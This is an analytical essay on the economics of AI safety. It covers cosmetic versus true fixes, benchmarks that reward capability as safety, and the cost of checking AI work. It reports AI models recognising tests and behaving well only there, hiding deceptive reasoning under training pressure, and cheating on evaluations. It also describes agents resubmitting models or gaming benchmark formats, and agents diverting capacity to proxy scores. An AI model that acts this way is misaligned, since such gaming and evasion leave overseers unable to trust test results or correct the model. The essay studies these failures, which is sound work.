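Suppose the fault in the worked example also causes small visible errors that drive customers away. A cosmetic fix stops the errors for $10m a year. The true fix costs $190m more and also removes the underlying fault. The extra spending saves society as a whole an expected $500m, but the developer's share of that saving is only $25m, so a developer that cares about profit buys the cosmetic fix.

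This weakens the hopeful argument that customers will force developers to solve the problem. Suppose the visible errors cost the developer $300m a year in lost profit. If the true fix were the only remedy, it would be worth buying, since its $200m cost is much less than the $325m of lost profit and expected damages. But the $10m alternative wins back the same customers and leaves the developer with no further reason to spend.

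The cosmetic fix may also make the harm harder to trace. Small errors are clues, and a hospital that has never seen the system make one has less reason to suspect it after a disaster. The developer can also point to its clean test results. If the tracing chance falls from 25% to 10%, the developer's expected payment becomes

1% × 10% × $10bn = $10m

By hiding the fault, the cosmetic fix now keeps the developer's customers and saves it $15m in expected damages. That saving alone is more than the fix cost, so the developer would gain from buying it even if the visible errors had never lost it a sale. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because the clues disappear whether or not the engineers believed they had removed the fault.

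| Developer's choice | Yearly cost of the fix | Expected damages | Developer's total | Expected harm left to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | $0 | $25m | $25m plus lost sales | $475m |
| Cosmetic fix, tracing chance still 25% | $10m | $25m | $35m | $475m |
| Cosmetic fix, tracing chance down to 10% | $10m | $10m | $20m | $490m |
| True fix | $200m | $0 | $200m | $0 |

The $10m price of the cosmetic fix is invented, but the result doesn't depend on it much. If the harm has a 25% chance of being traced to the developer, the developer prefers the cosmetic fix as long as it costs less than $175m. At 10%, that limit rises to $190m. The result is more sensitive to the price of the true fix. The developer would choose the true fix if it cost less than $35m, or less than $20m if the cosmetic fix also hides the evidence.

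### How much a good score is worth

Researchers have seldom, if ever, compared the cost of truly fixing a fault with the cost of only appearing to fix it, so the evidence on whether looking safe costs less is indirect. Some of it concerns an even cheaper option, which is to do no safety work and let the safety score rise on its own.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They combined dozens of models' results on ordinary knowledge and reasoning benchmarks into one capability score for each model. This single score captured about 70% of the variation in results among the chat models. They checked how closely the ranking of models by capability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark, with 100% meaning identical order. For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks matched one another at 67.5%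 on average.

Several safety benchmarks correlated more closely with capability than that. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which asks models to recognise everyday moral considerations, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. A developer could improve its scores on both by building the bigger model it was already planning, then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

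More capable models didn't score better on every safety benchmark. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the habit of repeating the user's preferred answer, they did worse, with a correlation of −66.8% between capability and score. Scores on three common bias tests were only loosely related to capability. Even where the correlation is high, safety may have improved, since a more capable system may make fewer dangerous mistakes. The models compared are now old, but one example remains relevant. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes a set of questions with clear answers that its makers intended only for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues found that results on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and that developers such as Google DeepMind nevertheless reported them as a measure of safety.

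Two years later, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and reached a similar conclusion about BBQ. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on the other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model. We can't tell whether they chose it because models that reason well score well on it or because everybody else uses it, but either way it misleads buyers who read it as a measure of bias.

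Desai and colleagues also found that model rankings often correlate only weakly across benchmarks for the same safety concept. This is partly because a word like "bias" covers several different things, and each benchmark may measure one of them well. The weak correlation still makes it easier for a developer to make a model look safe, because the developer chooses which results to announce. A model with an even chance of looking better than average on each of five unrelated benchmarks has a 97% chance of looking better than average on at least one.

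*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with AI agents. It compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was the best of the 18 at not completing harmful tasks but the worst at recognising harmless records, judging only 4% of them to be safe. A company could cite a respectable benchmark to call this model the safest, even though another would support calling it nearly useless for monitoring.

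One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, could also give a fairly good score for no judgment at all. It shows a model records of what agents did and asks whether each was unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, combines how many of the unsafe records the model catches with how many of its warnings are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge π is 52.7%, so the program gets an F1 score of 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A metric that gives equal weight to the safe records scores the program at 0.5, the same as guessing. The problem is easy to fix once someone notices it, and statisticians had known about this property of F1 for years. But a developer that trained its model to raise the headline F1 score could have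 achieved most of that score by making the model flag everything as unsafe.

Tests of this sort are also usually short. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed rely on isolated exchanges with a single model reply. A fault that emerges only during hours of independent work would not affect those scores. In the multitask model, a developer paid for such scores therefore earns no extra score-based pay by removing the fault.

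### When the system can recognise the test

An AI system may behave differently because it is being tested, which is a harder problem than a bad benchmark, which can be replaced. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. People designed that software to do this, but an AI system might acquire a similar pattern in training without anyone wanting it. The system wouldn't need to be conscious or have desires for this to happen.

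In their worked example, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, and that a misaligned assistant would write deliberately insecure code 1% of the time. It runs 1,000 tests and finds no insecure code. If a misaligned assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use, its chance of passing all of them is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, so the chance that the company's assistant is misaligned falls below one in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant recognises every test and behaves well in it, it is certain to pass, so the chance stays at 50%. Over the 10,000 uses that the company plans, a misaligned assistant would write insecure code about 100 times.

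Even imperfect recognition makes the tests less informative. If it lowered the assistant's rate of bad code in tests from 1% to 0.1%, a clean result on all 1,000 tests would leave a 27% chance that the assistant was misaligned. The company would have paid for the same tests and got far weaker assurance.

In an experiment published in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. Such actions became much rarer in tests. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. They couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement. The training may have partly fixed the problem and partly made the models look safer, and nobody could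 work out from the test results how much it did of each. The size of the awareness effect in other settings is uncertain, because Hsu and Arnesen saw no significant change when they told models only that an evaluation was under way.

Kovařík and colleagues describe a plainer example of a cosmetic fix. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning showed signs of deception. The signs eventually disappeared from the reasoning, but the bad behaviour continued. Although this was not a product release, it shows that training against the evidence of a fault can remove the evidence without removing the fault.

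### One model, three scores

In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had trouble estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It counts a result as cheating if the model got it by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

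The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those results. It was 11.3 hours if they counted as failures (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours), 71 hours if they were excluded (13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement.

These figures measure ability, and they show how far a score can move when the reader can't tell real work from the appearance of it. They don't show how hard it is to hide a safety fault. Someone who saw only that the tasks were completed would have credited the model with more than twenty times the time horizon it received under METR's usual rules. METR avoided this error by inspecting how the model got its results, which takes more effort than counting them.

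METR drew a conclusion about safety too, and it runs against the usual way of reading incident reports. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found this reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch something worse, partly because the company had avoided training against the model's written reasoning and had monitored its internal use extensively. If future models show far fewer faults, METR says it could become more worried, because they may have learned to evade detection. A sharp fall in visible misbehaviour is what an outsider would see after a true fix and also what an outsider would see after a cosmetic one. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

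### When removing the fault is cheap

The best evidence on the other side comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, where two of the three authors work or hold fellowships.

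Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again. The score combined three to five benchmarks of the same fault, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. The agents never saw the test questions. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

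For each fault, the researchers also held back a benchmark that the agents' instructions never mentioned. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The researchers then picked the leading method with the best hidden score and applied it to models up to 4.7 times the size, where the gains persisted. They also tested it with Petri, an automated audit that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it did better than the untrained model on almost every fault and at almost every conversation length. The Petri result is the stronger check on the chosen methods, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to help choose them.

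A method that had only learned to satisfy the visible tests should have gained little on a hidden one. When Chen and colleagues let the agents work towards a single benchmark, the improvement indeed did not generalise. When the agents had to satisfy several different benchmarks at once, they found methods that changed the behaviour more broadly. In the multitask model, *k* was negative in this second case, because effort on the visible score also produced improvement that the score didn't measure. It is encouraging that whoever designs the tests can apparently influence *k*, although a developer that designs its own tests is free to use only one benchmark.

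The fixes were also cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of graphics processors. The researchers paid human specialists $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. They collected ideas from 28 of these specialists on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The researchers point out that the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

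Chen and colleagues also tried a model closer to a commercial product than the small open models. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model's safety score on Petri was 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples. The researchers rejected methods that made the model more likely to recognise a test. But Petri was both the agent's target and the measure of its success, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the results on the hidden benchmarks.

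The agents sometimes tried cosmetic fixes of their own. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance, and in ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its fault, and the researchers reported none as a final method. Cheating gained the agents little in this experiment, where a monitor read the code before every run and a second reviewed the full record afterwards. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

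If true fixes cost this little in commercial systems, the worked example would have a different result, because a developer that could remove its fault for less than $35m would do so without prompting from a court or regulator. Such low costs may be realistic for faults that somebody has already learned to measure in several ways. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their gains last through lengthy further training on other tasks, which commercial models usually undergo, and they looked for lost ability in only three areas.

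However, the faults in their study all had public benchmarks, whereas ordinary testing doesn't reveal the fault in the worked example. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to judge. Automated research on such tasks could contain systematic errors that neither the humans nor the agents notice, even if no agent attempts sabotage. The developer would then pay for a real fix, receive a cosmetic one and believe the problem was solved.

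Once a hidden fault has caused harm and somebody has traced it, researchers can build benchmarks for it, and the cost of a true fix may fall quickly. This comes too late for the first victims, and it never happens for a fault that nobody traces. Chen and colleagues propose training a system on the record of earlier generations of models to predict which faults the next generation will have, so that researchers could write the tests before the harm occurs. A fault with no precedent in that record would be the hardest to predict.

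## When checking costs more than the firm will pay

Someone has to recognise a fault before anyone can write a test for it, and that usually takes an expert's time. AI has made much work cheaper to produce than to check. A company may therefore use AI for tasks whose results nobody has properly checked, because checking them would cost more than the company expects checking to save.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The model relies on AI continuing to get cheaper while expert attention does not, rather than on an exact definition of AGI.

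### Two costs

Every task in the model has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The first is

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

Knowledge here means public information plus the company's own data. As computing power and knowledge grow, the cost falls, and a firm gives the task to AI once the cost drops below a human wage. The second is

cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the truth shows / expert's experience

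A coding error that stops a program from running shows up within a few milliseconds, while a bad investment takes several years to show up. Experience lowers the cost of checking because a veteran can often foresee a bad result without waiting for it.

Suppose the wage is 100 and the expert's experience is 10, in arbitrary units. Checking costs 20 if the truth becomes known after a delay of 2, and 500 if the delay is 50. A firm that budgets 50 to check each task would pay for the first check but not the second, so only the first task counts as verifiable.

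Catalini and colleagues multiply the wage by the whole delay because they reason that the expert stays answerable for the outcome all that time and has to be paid for it. An expert who spends an afternoon reviewing an investment might be answerable for it for the next five years. Their cost to verify therefore combines the cost of finding out whether the work is sound with the cost of having someone answerable for it. An insurer could take over the second cost without reducing the first.

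Hiring a better expert doesn't always help either. If an expert with four times the experience earns eight times the wage, each check costs twice as much.

### How the harm can outgrow the deployment

In a hypothetical economy with 100 kinds of task, AI can do 70 more cheaply than people, and firms can afford to check 50. The measurability gap is the difference between these two figures, or 20 percentage points. But only 42 tasks are in both groups, so AI does 28 tasks that firms can't afford to check. The gap understates this number because it also subtracts the eight checkable tasks that AI can't yet do more cheaply than people.

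The verifiable share is the part of the AI's work that firms can afford to check, in this case 42 out of 70, or 60%. The model's harm term, X, is

X = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × deployed AI labour

Alignment is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely AI labour as a whole follows human intentions. The table compares this economy with a later one in which AI is more capable and firms can afford less checking. All the figures are invented.

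| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI does more cheaply than people | 70 | 90 |
| Tasks firms can afford to check | 50 | 40 |
| Tasks in both groups | 42 | 36 |
| Verifiable share | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Alignment | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Deployed AI labour | 100 units | 300 units |
| Harm, X | 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 300 = 36 |

Deployment triples, but harm rises ninefold because the unchecked share of the work also grows by half and the misaligned share doubles. The economy gets more useful work too, but checked AI labour only doubles, from 60 units to 120.

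Firms might be able to check less in the later economy because AI has taken over the work that used to train experts. In the model, experience settles at the amount of practice people get divided by the rate at which skills fade. If AI does the junior jobs and practice halves, experience eventually halves too, and the cost to verify doubles if wages stay the same. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to others. That fits the claim that AI is taking over junior work, but it's too early to know whether there will be fewer experts in ten years.

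Experts also weaken their own position by checking, because each correction they make can become training data. That makes the task cheaper to automate and can widen the gap.

Alignment falls in the model because people correct a smaller part of what AI does. If conditions stay constant, it settles at

alignment = human effort / (human effort + sensitivity × gap)

Human effort is the time people spend steering and checking AI, and sensitivity is how quickly AI drifts from their intentions without that effort. With an effort of 0.18 and a sensitivity of 0.1 in both economies, alignment is 0.90 in the earlier economy, where the gap is 0.2, and 0.78 in the later one, where the gap is 0.5. The later figure is close to the 0.8 in the table.

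### Harm that looks like output

Catalini and colleagues call X a Trojan Horse because it looks like something valuable. Smoke from a steelworks is easy to tell apart from the steel, but an AI coding agent may produce a program that passes every test, ships on time and contains a security hole. The customer pays the developer and deployer, and the damage appears only when someone finds the hole. Their other examples are a tutoring system that keeps students happy by giving them the answers, and a trading system that earns steady profits by taking on a small risk of ruin.

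*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) connects this with Akerlof's analysis of the used-car market. AI can produce convincing certificates of quality for both good and bad work, which would take away one of the ways buyers still have to tell them apart.

The equations don't fully match this description. Catalini and colleagues write that measured GDP would boom as agents chase the wrong targets, but their output equation counts only checked AI labour, so it leaves out the worthless work that is supposed to inflate GDP. It also leaves out good work that nobody checked, even though a sound program is still useful to a customer if nobody reviewed it. In the later economy 180 units go unchecked, and at an alignment of 0.8 about 144 of them do what people wanted, yet they add nothing to output.

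The harm formula also assumes that checked and unchecked work are equally aligned, but a system that can tell when it is being tested may misbehave only when it isn't. If all the misaligned work in the table were unchecked, the harm would be 10 units instead of 4 in the earlier economy, and 60 instead of 36 in the later one. However, a firm that checks its riskiest tasks first could keep the harm below the formula's figure.

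### Too costly to check, or impossible

Some work goes unchecked because checking costs too much, and some because nobody knows how to check it. A company could hire engineers to read every line of a huge program written by AI, but that might cost more than the program is worth. Nobody can tell today whether a long-term corporate strategy will succeed, however carefully they read it, because the world keeps changing.

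The developer in the worked example expects to pay only $25m in damages, so it wouldn't spend $100m a year on reviewers who could reliably stop the hidden failure. It would hire them if it had to pay for the full $500m of expected harm.

If no reviewer could recognise the fault, spending even $500m on checking would not reveal it. A developer that had to pay for all the harm might still withhold the system or limit what it was allowed to do. Catalini and colleagues also recommend designing systems to fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody can supervise them.

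Checking is sometimes far easier than doing the work. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how an AI system found it. Checking can also be harder, as with thalidomide, which chemists could make before anyone could verify its long-term effects.

Tasks can also become easier to check over time. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the research, describes the time a person needs to check AI's work as fixed by biology, but the model itself allows monitoring tools to shorten the delay before the truth is known. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that checking may be expensive in some fields only because nobody has invested in tools for it. If so, the problem should shrink as the tools improve. The cheap fixes that Chen and colleagues found depended on such investment, since other researchers had already built several benchmarks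 for each fault.

The amount of checking also doesn't always have to grow with the amount of work. If 1% of an AI system's jobs are faulty, the chance that 300 randomly chosen jobs are all sound is about 5% (0.99^300). A company that checks 300 and finds no faults can therefore be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 1%, whether the system does ten thousand jobs a year or ten million. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to resort to sampling, but they count the jobs outside the sample as unverified, which understates how much a firm can infer about those jobs from the sample.

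Sampling works much less well for rare disasters. For a fault that appears once in a million jobs, the company would need to check about three million jobs to be equally confident, and its reviewers would have to recognise the fault. Too little checking is therefore most serious for failures like the one in the worked example, which are rare, severe and hard to spot.

### When AI checks AI

A firm can save on expert wages by having one AI system check another. The model includes such checks, and their cost falls towards zero as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues warn that the saving may be illusory, because systems built in similar ways tend to miss the same errors. If the checking system has the same flaw that caused a mistake, it will approve the mistake. More work then counts as verified while alignment gets worse.

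Experiments on AI judges, which are models that grade other models' work, support the claim about shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had each judge mark the answers of many other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It understated the accuracy of stronger models. A company that uses its best model to check its cheaper ones may therefore overestimate their accuracy.

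Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges in a group of ten. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At the same correlation, a hundred judges would be worth 4.6 independent ones, and adding more would never bring that to five. Accounting for the judges' shared errors can change which product looks better. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only if they ignored those errors.

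Choosing judges from different companies may not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the answers of nine models from seven families with human judgements about how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The nine models were equivalent to about two independent votes, and the panel did not perform meaningfully better than its best member.

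*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge, at grading work against written criteria. The two types made many of the same errors, and their errors remained correlated when the researchers switched to each vendor's more advanced models. Part of the reason may be that the human graders disagreed with each other or followed unwritten conventions, so some of the shared "errors" could be reasonable readings of unclear criteria.

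These experiments measured honest grading mistakes, not how often an AI checker would miss a system that was hiding something. They also don't show that AI checking is worse than no checking. Suppose a coding assistant makes an error in 10 of every 100 jobs. A checker with independent blind spots misses a fifth of the errors and leaves 2. One that shares the assistant's blind spots misses three-fifths and leaves 6, which is still better than 10. False confidence does harm mainly by encouraging people to use the system more. If a manager believes that only 2 errors remain and runs five times as many jobs, the company ends up with 30 errors.

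A small amount of human checking can correct much of this false confidence. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a few trusted examples to find out how accurate they are and which mistakes they share. Having experts check the judges is much cheaper than having them review every job. This method works only for faults that the trusted examples contain, so a fault that the experts don't know about could go undetected.

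### Criticism of the model

Catalini and colleagues list the study as a working paper. They don't estimate any of its main parameters from data, including how fast alignment drifts and how much worse the drift gets when AI does the checking. The model therefore shows how harm might grow faster than deployment, but we can't use it to predict whether the factor will be nine, two or less than one.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the study fun in his newsletter, *Import AI 447*, and took its warning about unchecked work seriously, but he wondered whether it was "theory slop". Parts of it read to him like AI-generated text, and he thought the economic theory seemed to be there more for show than to support the argument. He admitted that he had no way of knowing. In the acknowledgements, the human authors thank ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for their work on the manuscript and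 say that they themselves supplied the intent and the verification. Using AI doesn't make an equation wrong, but the study's output equation leaves out the counterfeit output, which gives Clark's complaint some support.

*Theory Slop*, a blog post that its author drafted with AI help, makes more specific objections. One is that a true AGI could check its own work, which would end the shortage of human checkers. This confuses ability with trustworthiness. A brilliant accountant can audit the books they keep, but the business owner still has reason to want someone else to do it.

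The blogger also argues that doctors, lawyers and engineers already risk their careers if they sign off on work they haven't checked. That is true and consistent with the model, since Catalini and colleagues expect firms to pay for experts in fields such as healthcare and finance, where mistakes are expensive for whoever makes them. But licences do less to deter hidden failures, because these are hard to trace to anyone.

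The blogger also objects to the evidence for shared blind spots. The study cites research on how models deteriorate when developers train them on other models' output, but training and checking are different tasks. This criticism of the citation is fair, though the experiments on AI judges support the same claim more directly.

The closest thing to a reply is Farsight's interview with Catalini, *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*. When the interviewer suggested that the argument fits software better than other fields, Catalini agreed that software is special because it has quick feedback and plenty of automated tests. But he expects the same pattern wherever people can track and grade the work, including legal due diligence and medical triage. He also conceded that new tools for checking AI can introduce new errors, but said that good tools reduce what a person has to review, much as a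 cockpit summarises an aircraft's behaviour for its pilot. He gave no measurements showing that the tools would save more checking than they create.

### Where the budget comes from

The model's main weakness for working out how developers and the public share losses is that it takes the checking budget as given. It also subtracts X from the whole economy's resources without dividing it among developers, deployers, customers and strangers, so it shows how large the harm is but not who bears it.

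Catalini and colleagues begin to fill the gap in an extension, leaving the full treatment for a later version. There the firm chooses the budget that minimises the cost of checking plus the part of the harm it has to pay for. Suppose each unit of X costs society $10m, and the firm pays 5% of it, as the developer in the worked example does ($25m of $500m). In the later economy, checking one more percentage point of the work prevents

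0.2 × 0.01 × 300 = 0.6 units of harm

This is worth $6m to society but only $300,000 to the firm, so the firm won't pay for a check that costs between $300,000 and $6m, even though society would benefit from it.

The same calculation suggests that the ninefold rise in harm may be an overestimate. One more percentage point of checking was worth only $50,000 to the firm in the earlier economy, and is now worth six times as much. A firm that responded to this stronger incentive would raise its checking budget and prevent some of the extra harm. A firm that pays for none of the harm would have no such incentive in either economy.

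The person who decides how carefully to check may not be the firm's owner either. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) derives checking effort from the costs and benefits to the individual worker. A worker who finds an error in the AI's work has to redo the task, so careful checking costs more than the time spent looking. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the worker's checks catch 80% of the errors, and redoing a task costs the worker $100 of effort. The expected cost of corrections is then

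10% × 80% × $100 = $8 per task

A worker who doesn't look avoids both the $8 and the cost of looking. Small changes in these costs can also cause sudden jumps in how much a worker delegates or checks. A firm could budget generously for checking and still employ people who approve the AI's work without reading it.

Firms that choose their own budgets don't necessarily check too little. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners decide how much to spend on AI capacity and on verification, such as hidden tests that stop an agent from getting credit for code that only appears to work. Each unit of verification cuts the agent's remaining incentive to chase its score by 63%. If the firms don't face a common risk of losses, a small coordinated cut in verification would make society better off. If they do face that risk, verification also makes those losses less likely.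 Even with the common risk held fixed, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification improves welfare, because the agents waste less effort on their scores and the firms get almost the same amount of useful work.

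## Market pressure and charges on AI capacity

Market pressure, as well as checking, might restrain a misaligned AI system. A firm pays for its AI's computing capacity whether or not the AI uses it productively, so wasted capacity reduces the firm's income. Competition may add to the pressure, because a firm whose AI makes expensive mistakes can lose business to a rival. Neither pressure requires a court or a regulator. A government could increase the pressure by taxing AI capacity, or it could subsidize safety work.

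### An agent with two aims

Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements, which the world's central banks own, examines the first force in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. (The views are his own, not the bank's.) In his model, each firm hands computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent splits it between useful work, which earns the firm a profit, and an unauthorised task that earns a proxy score, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Pinter calls the second use diversion. The agent chooses the split that maximises

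m × Π(A − b) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

Here *A* is the firm's capacity and *b* the part diverted, so Π(A − b) is the profit from what is left. The weight on the proxy score is *ψ*, and *b₀* sets how quickly the reward for further diversion shrinks. The remaining term, *m*, is the share of its profit that the firm can expect to keep. It is less than 1 because of the risk of a common loss, an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output. The probability of that event, *q*, rises with *X*, the total diversion by all firms:

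q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

m = 1 − q + ρq

The parameter *ξ* is the sensitivity of the risk to diversion, and *ρ* is the share of output that survives a loss. Pinter cites the July break-in at Hugging Face as an example of how one firm's agents can damage others.

Market pressure partly limits how much capacity AI agents divert from useful work to raising a proxy score, even if nobody detects the diversion. Firms need people to work alongside the AI, so when agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful AI work becomes more valuable because it is scarcer and the labour that goes with it is cheaper. Each further diversion therefore sacrifices more profit, which discourages an agent that gives some weight to profit.

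The risk of a common loss has the opposite effect. As diversion rises, firms can expect to keep less of their profit, but the proxy score keeps its full value. Useful work therefore becomes less attractive relative to the score, and agents divert more. For example, a coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster wipes out the firm's income next month.

### Why a bad outcome can last

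The model has only one possible outcome when the risk of a common loss is fixed, but it can have three when that risk depends on what agents do. The table shows one of Pinter's examples. The diversion levels are his, and the other rows follow from his equations.

| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Chance of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
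| Share of profit firms expect to keep | 86% | 18% | 2% |
| Value of a little more useful work, before any loss | 0.205 | 0.282 | 1.023 |
| The same value times the share kept | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Reward for a little more diversion | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The last two rows match in every column, so an agent has no reason to change what it is doing. Between the first column and the last, the marginal value of useful work rises fivefold, but the share of profit that firms expect to keep falls by a factor of almost 40. Prices still have a restraining effect, but the effect of the risk is much larger.

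The low- and high-diversion outcomes can both last because each confirms the expectations behind it. If agents expect others to divert little, profit is worth pursuing, so they divert little themselves. If they expect a disaster, they chase the score instead and make the disaster likely. The middle outcome is unstable because a slight rise in expected diversion leads agents to divert even more than they expected, and a slight fall leads them to divert even less. The example is extreme, since a common loss destroys 99% of output.

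The same example shows how a misaligned aim can stay hidden. If the weight on the proxy score is 0.018 instead of 0.023, one possible outcome is that the agents divert no capacity, because they always gain more from useful work. In another possible outcome, the same agents, with the same aims, divert more than three-quarters of their capacity. Someone who studied the agents only in the first outcome would not detect the misaligned aim.

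This restraint depends on the agent giving weight to the firm's profit. An agent that pursued only its score would divert everything. Pinter also assumes that owners know what their agents are pursuing but can't control it, whereas the owner of a system with a hidden failure doesn't know what the system is pursuing.

### What investors leave out

An owner deciding how much AI capacity to install can foresee how its own agent will use it. But each firm in the model is too small to affect wages or the common risk, so the owner takes both as given. The owner therefore ignores three costs that arise when all firms expand together.

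The most direct cost of expanding AI capacity is that everyone becomes more likely to lose part of their income. Expansion also raises the demand for workers and therefore their pay, which makes useful AI work less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than any single owner had allowed for. The higher pay itself is a transfer from owners to workers, not a cost to society. Any extra diversion also makes a common loss more likely, which gives agents less reason to pursue profit and leads them to divert even more.

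In Pinter's example, the last unit of capacity costs 0.200 to install and brings its owner a benefit of the same size, but it brings society only 0.141. Cutting all firms' capacity a little therefore makes people better off, and the best level is about 14% below the market level. If firms have to hire their workers before the agents divide up the capacity, the wage cost disappears. The two costs from the common risk remain, so a small cut still helps.

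### When a charge backfires

A government could achieve such a cut by charging firms for each unit of capacity they install. The argument is simple with only one industry, but with two, a charge on the wrong one can do harm. Suppose one industry makes software, the other makes consumer devices, and customers need both. If device makers install more AI capacity, they produce more devices and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software then rises, useful work on software pays better, and the software agents divert less. A charge on device makers' capacity has the opposite effect, so the software agents divert more.

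In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61% of capacity in the first industry and 0.25% in the second. The table shows the effect per unit of charge when the charge is very small.

| Charge on | Change in total diversion | Change in human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| The industry with heavy diversion | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| The industry with little diversion | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both industries | −0.256 | +0.022 |

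To charge the right industry, a regulator would need to know where the diversion is, and it is least likely to know this when the failure is hidden. An industry that reports many incidents may just be better at finding them. A common charge avoids this problem but is less precise. When Pinter varied how strongly the agents in each industry valued their scores, the common charge raised welfare in all 27 combinations he tried, but the gain was small. A charge equal to a tenth of the average marginal cost of installing capacity raised welfare by the same amount as a 0.047% rise in consumption. The risk of backfiring also disappears if customers can easily substitute one industry's product for the other's.

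The model does not include foreign firms, and a charge in one country might move capacity abroad without reducing the common risk. Catalini and colleagues consider slowing automation futile for a similar reason, since firms and nations both have strong incentives to press ahead. They want governments to make deployers pay for the risks they create and to fund better checking. Their objection to slowing automation is weaker against a charge that several large countries adopt together.

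More checking doesn't always help in Pinter's model either. It raises useful output and therefore wages, so each owner gains less than it expected. Moving a little money from capacity to checking helps, but only because it lowers the risk of a common loss.

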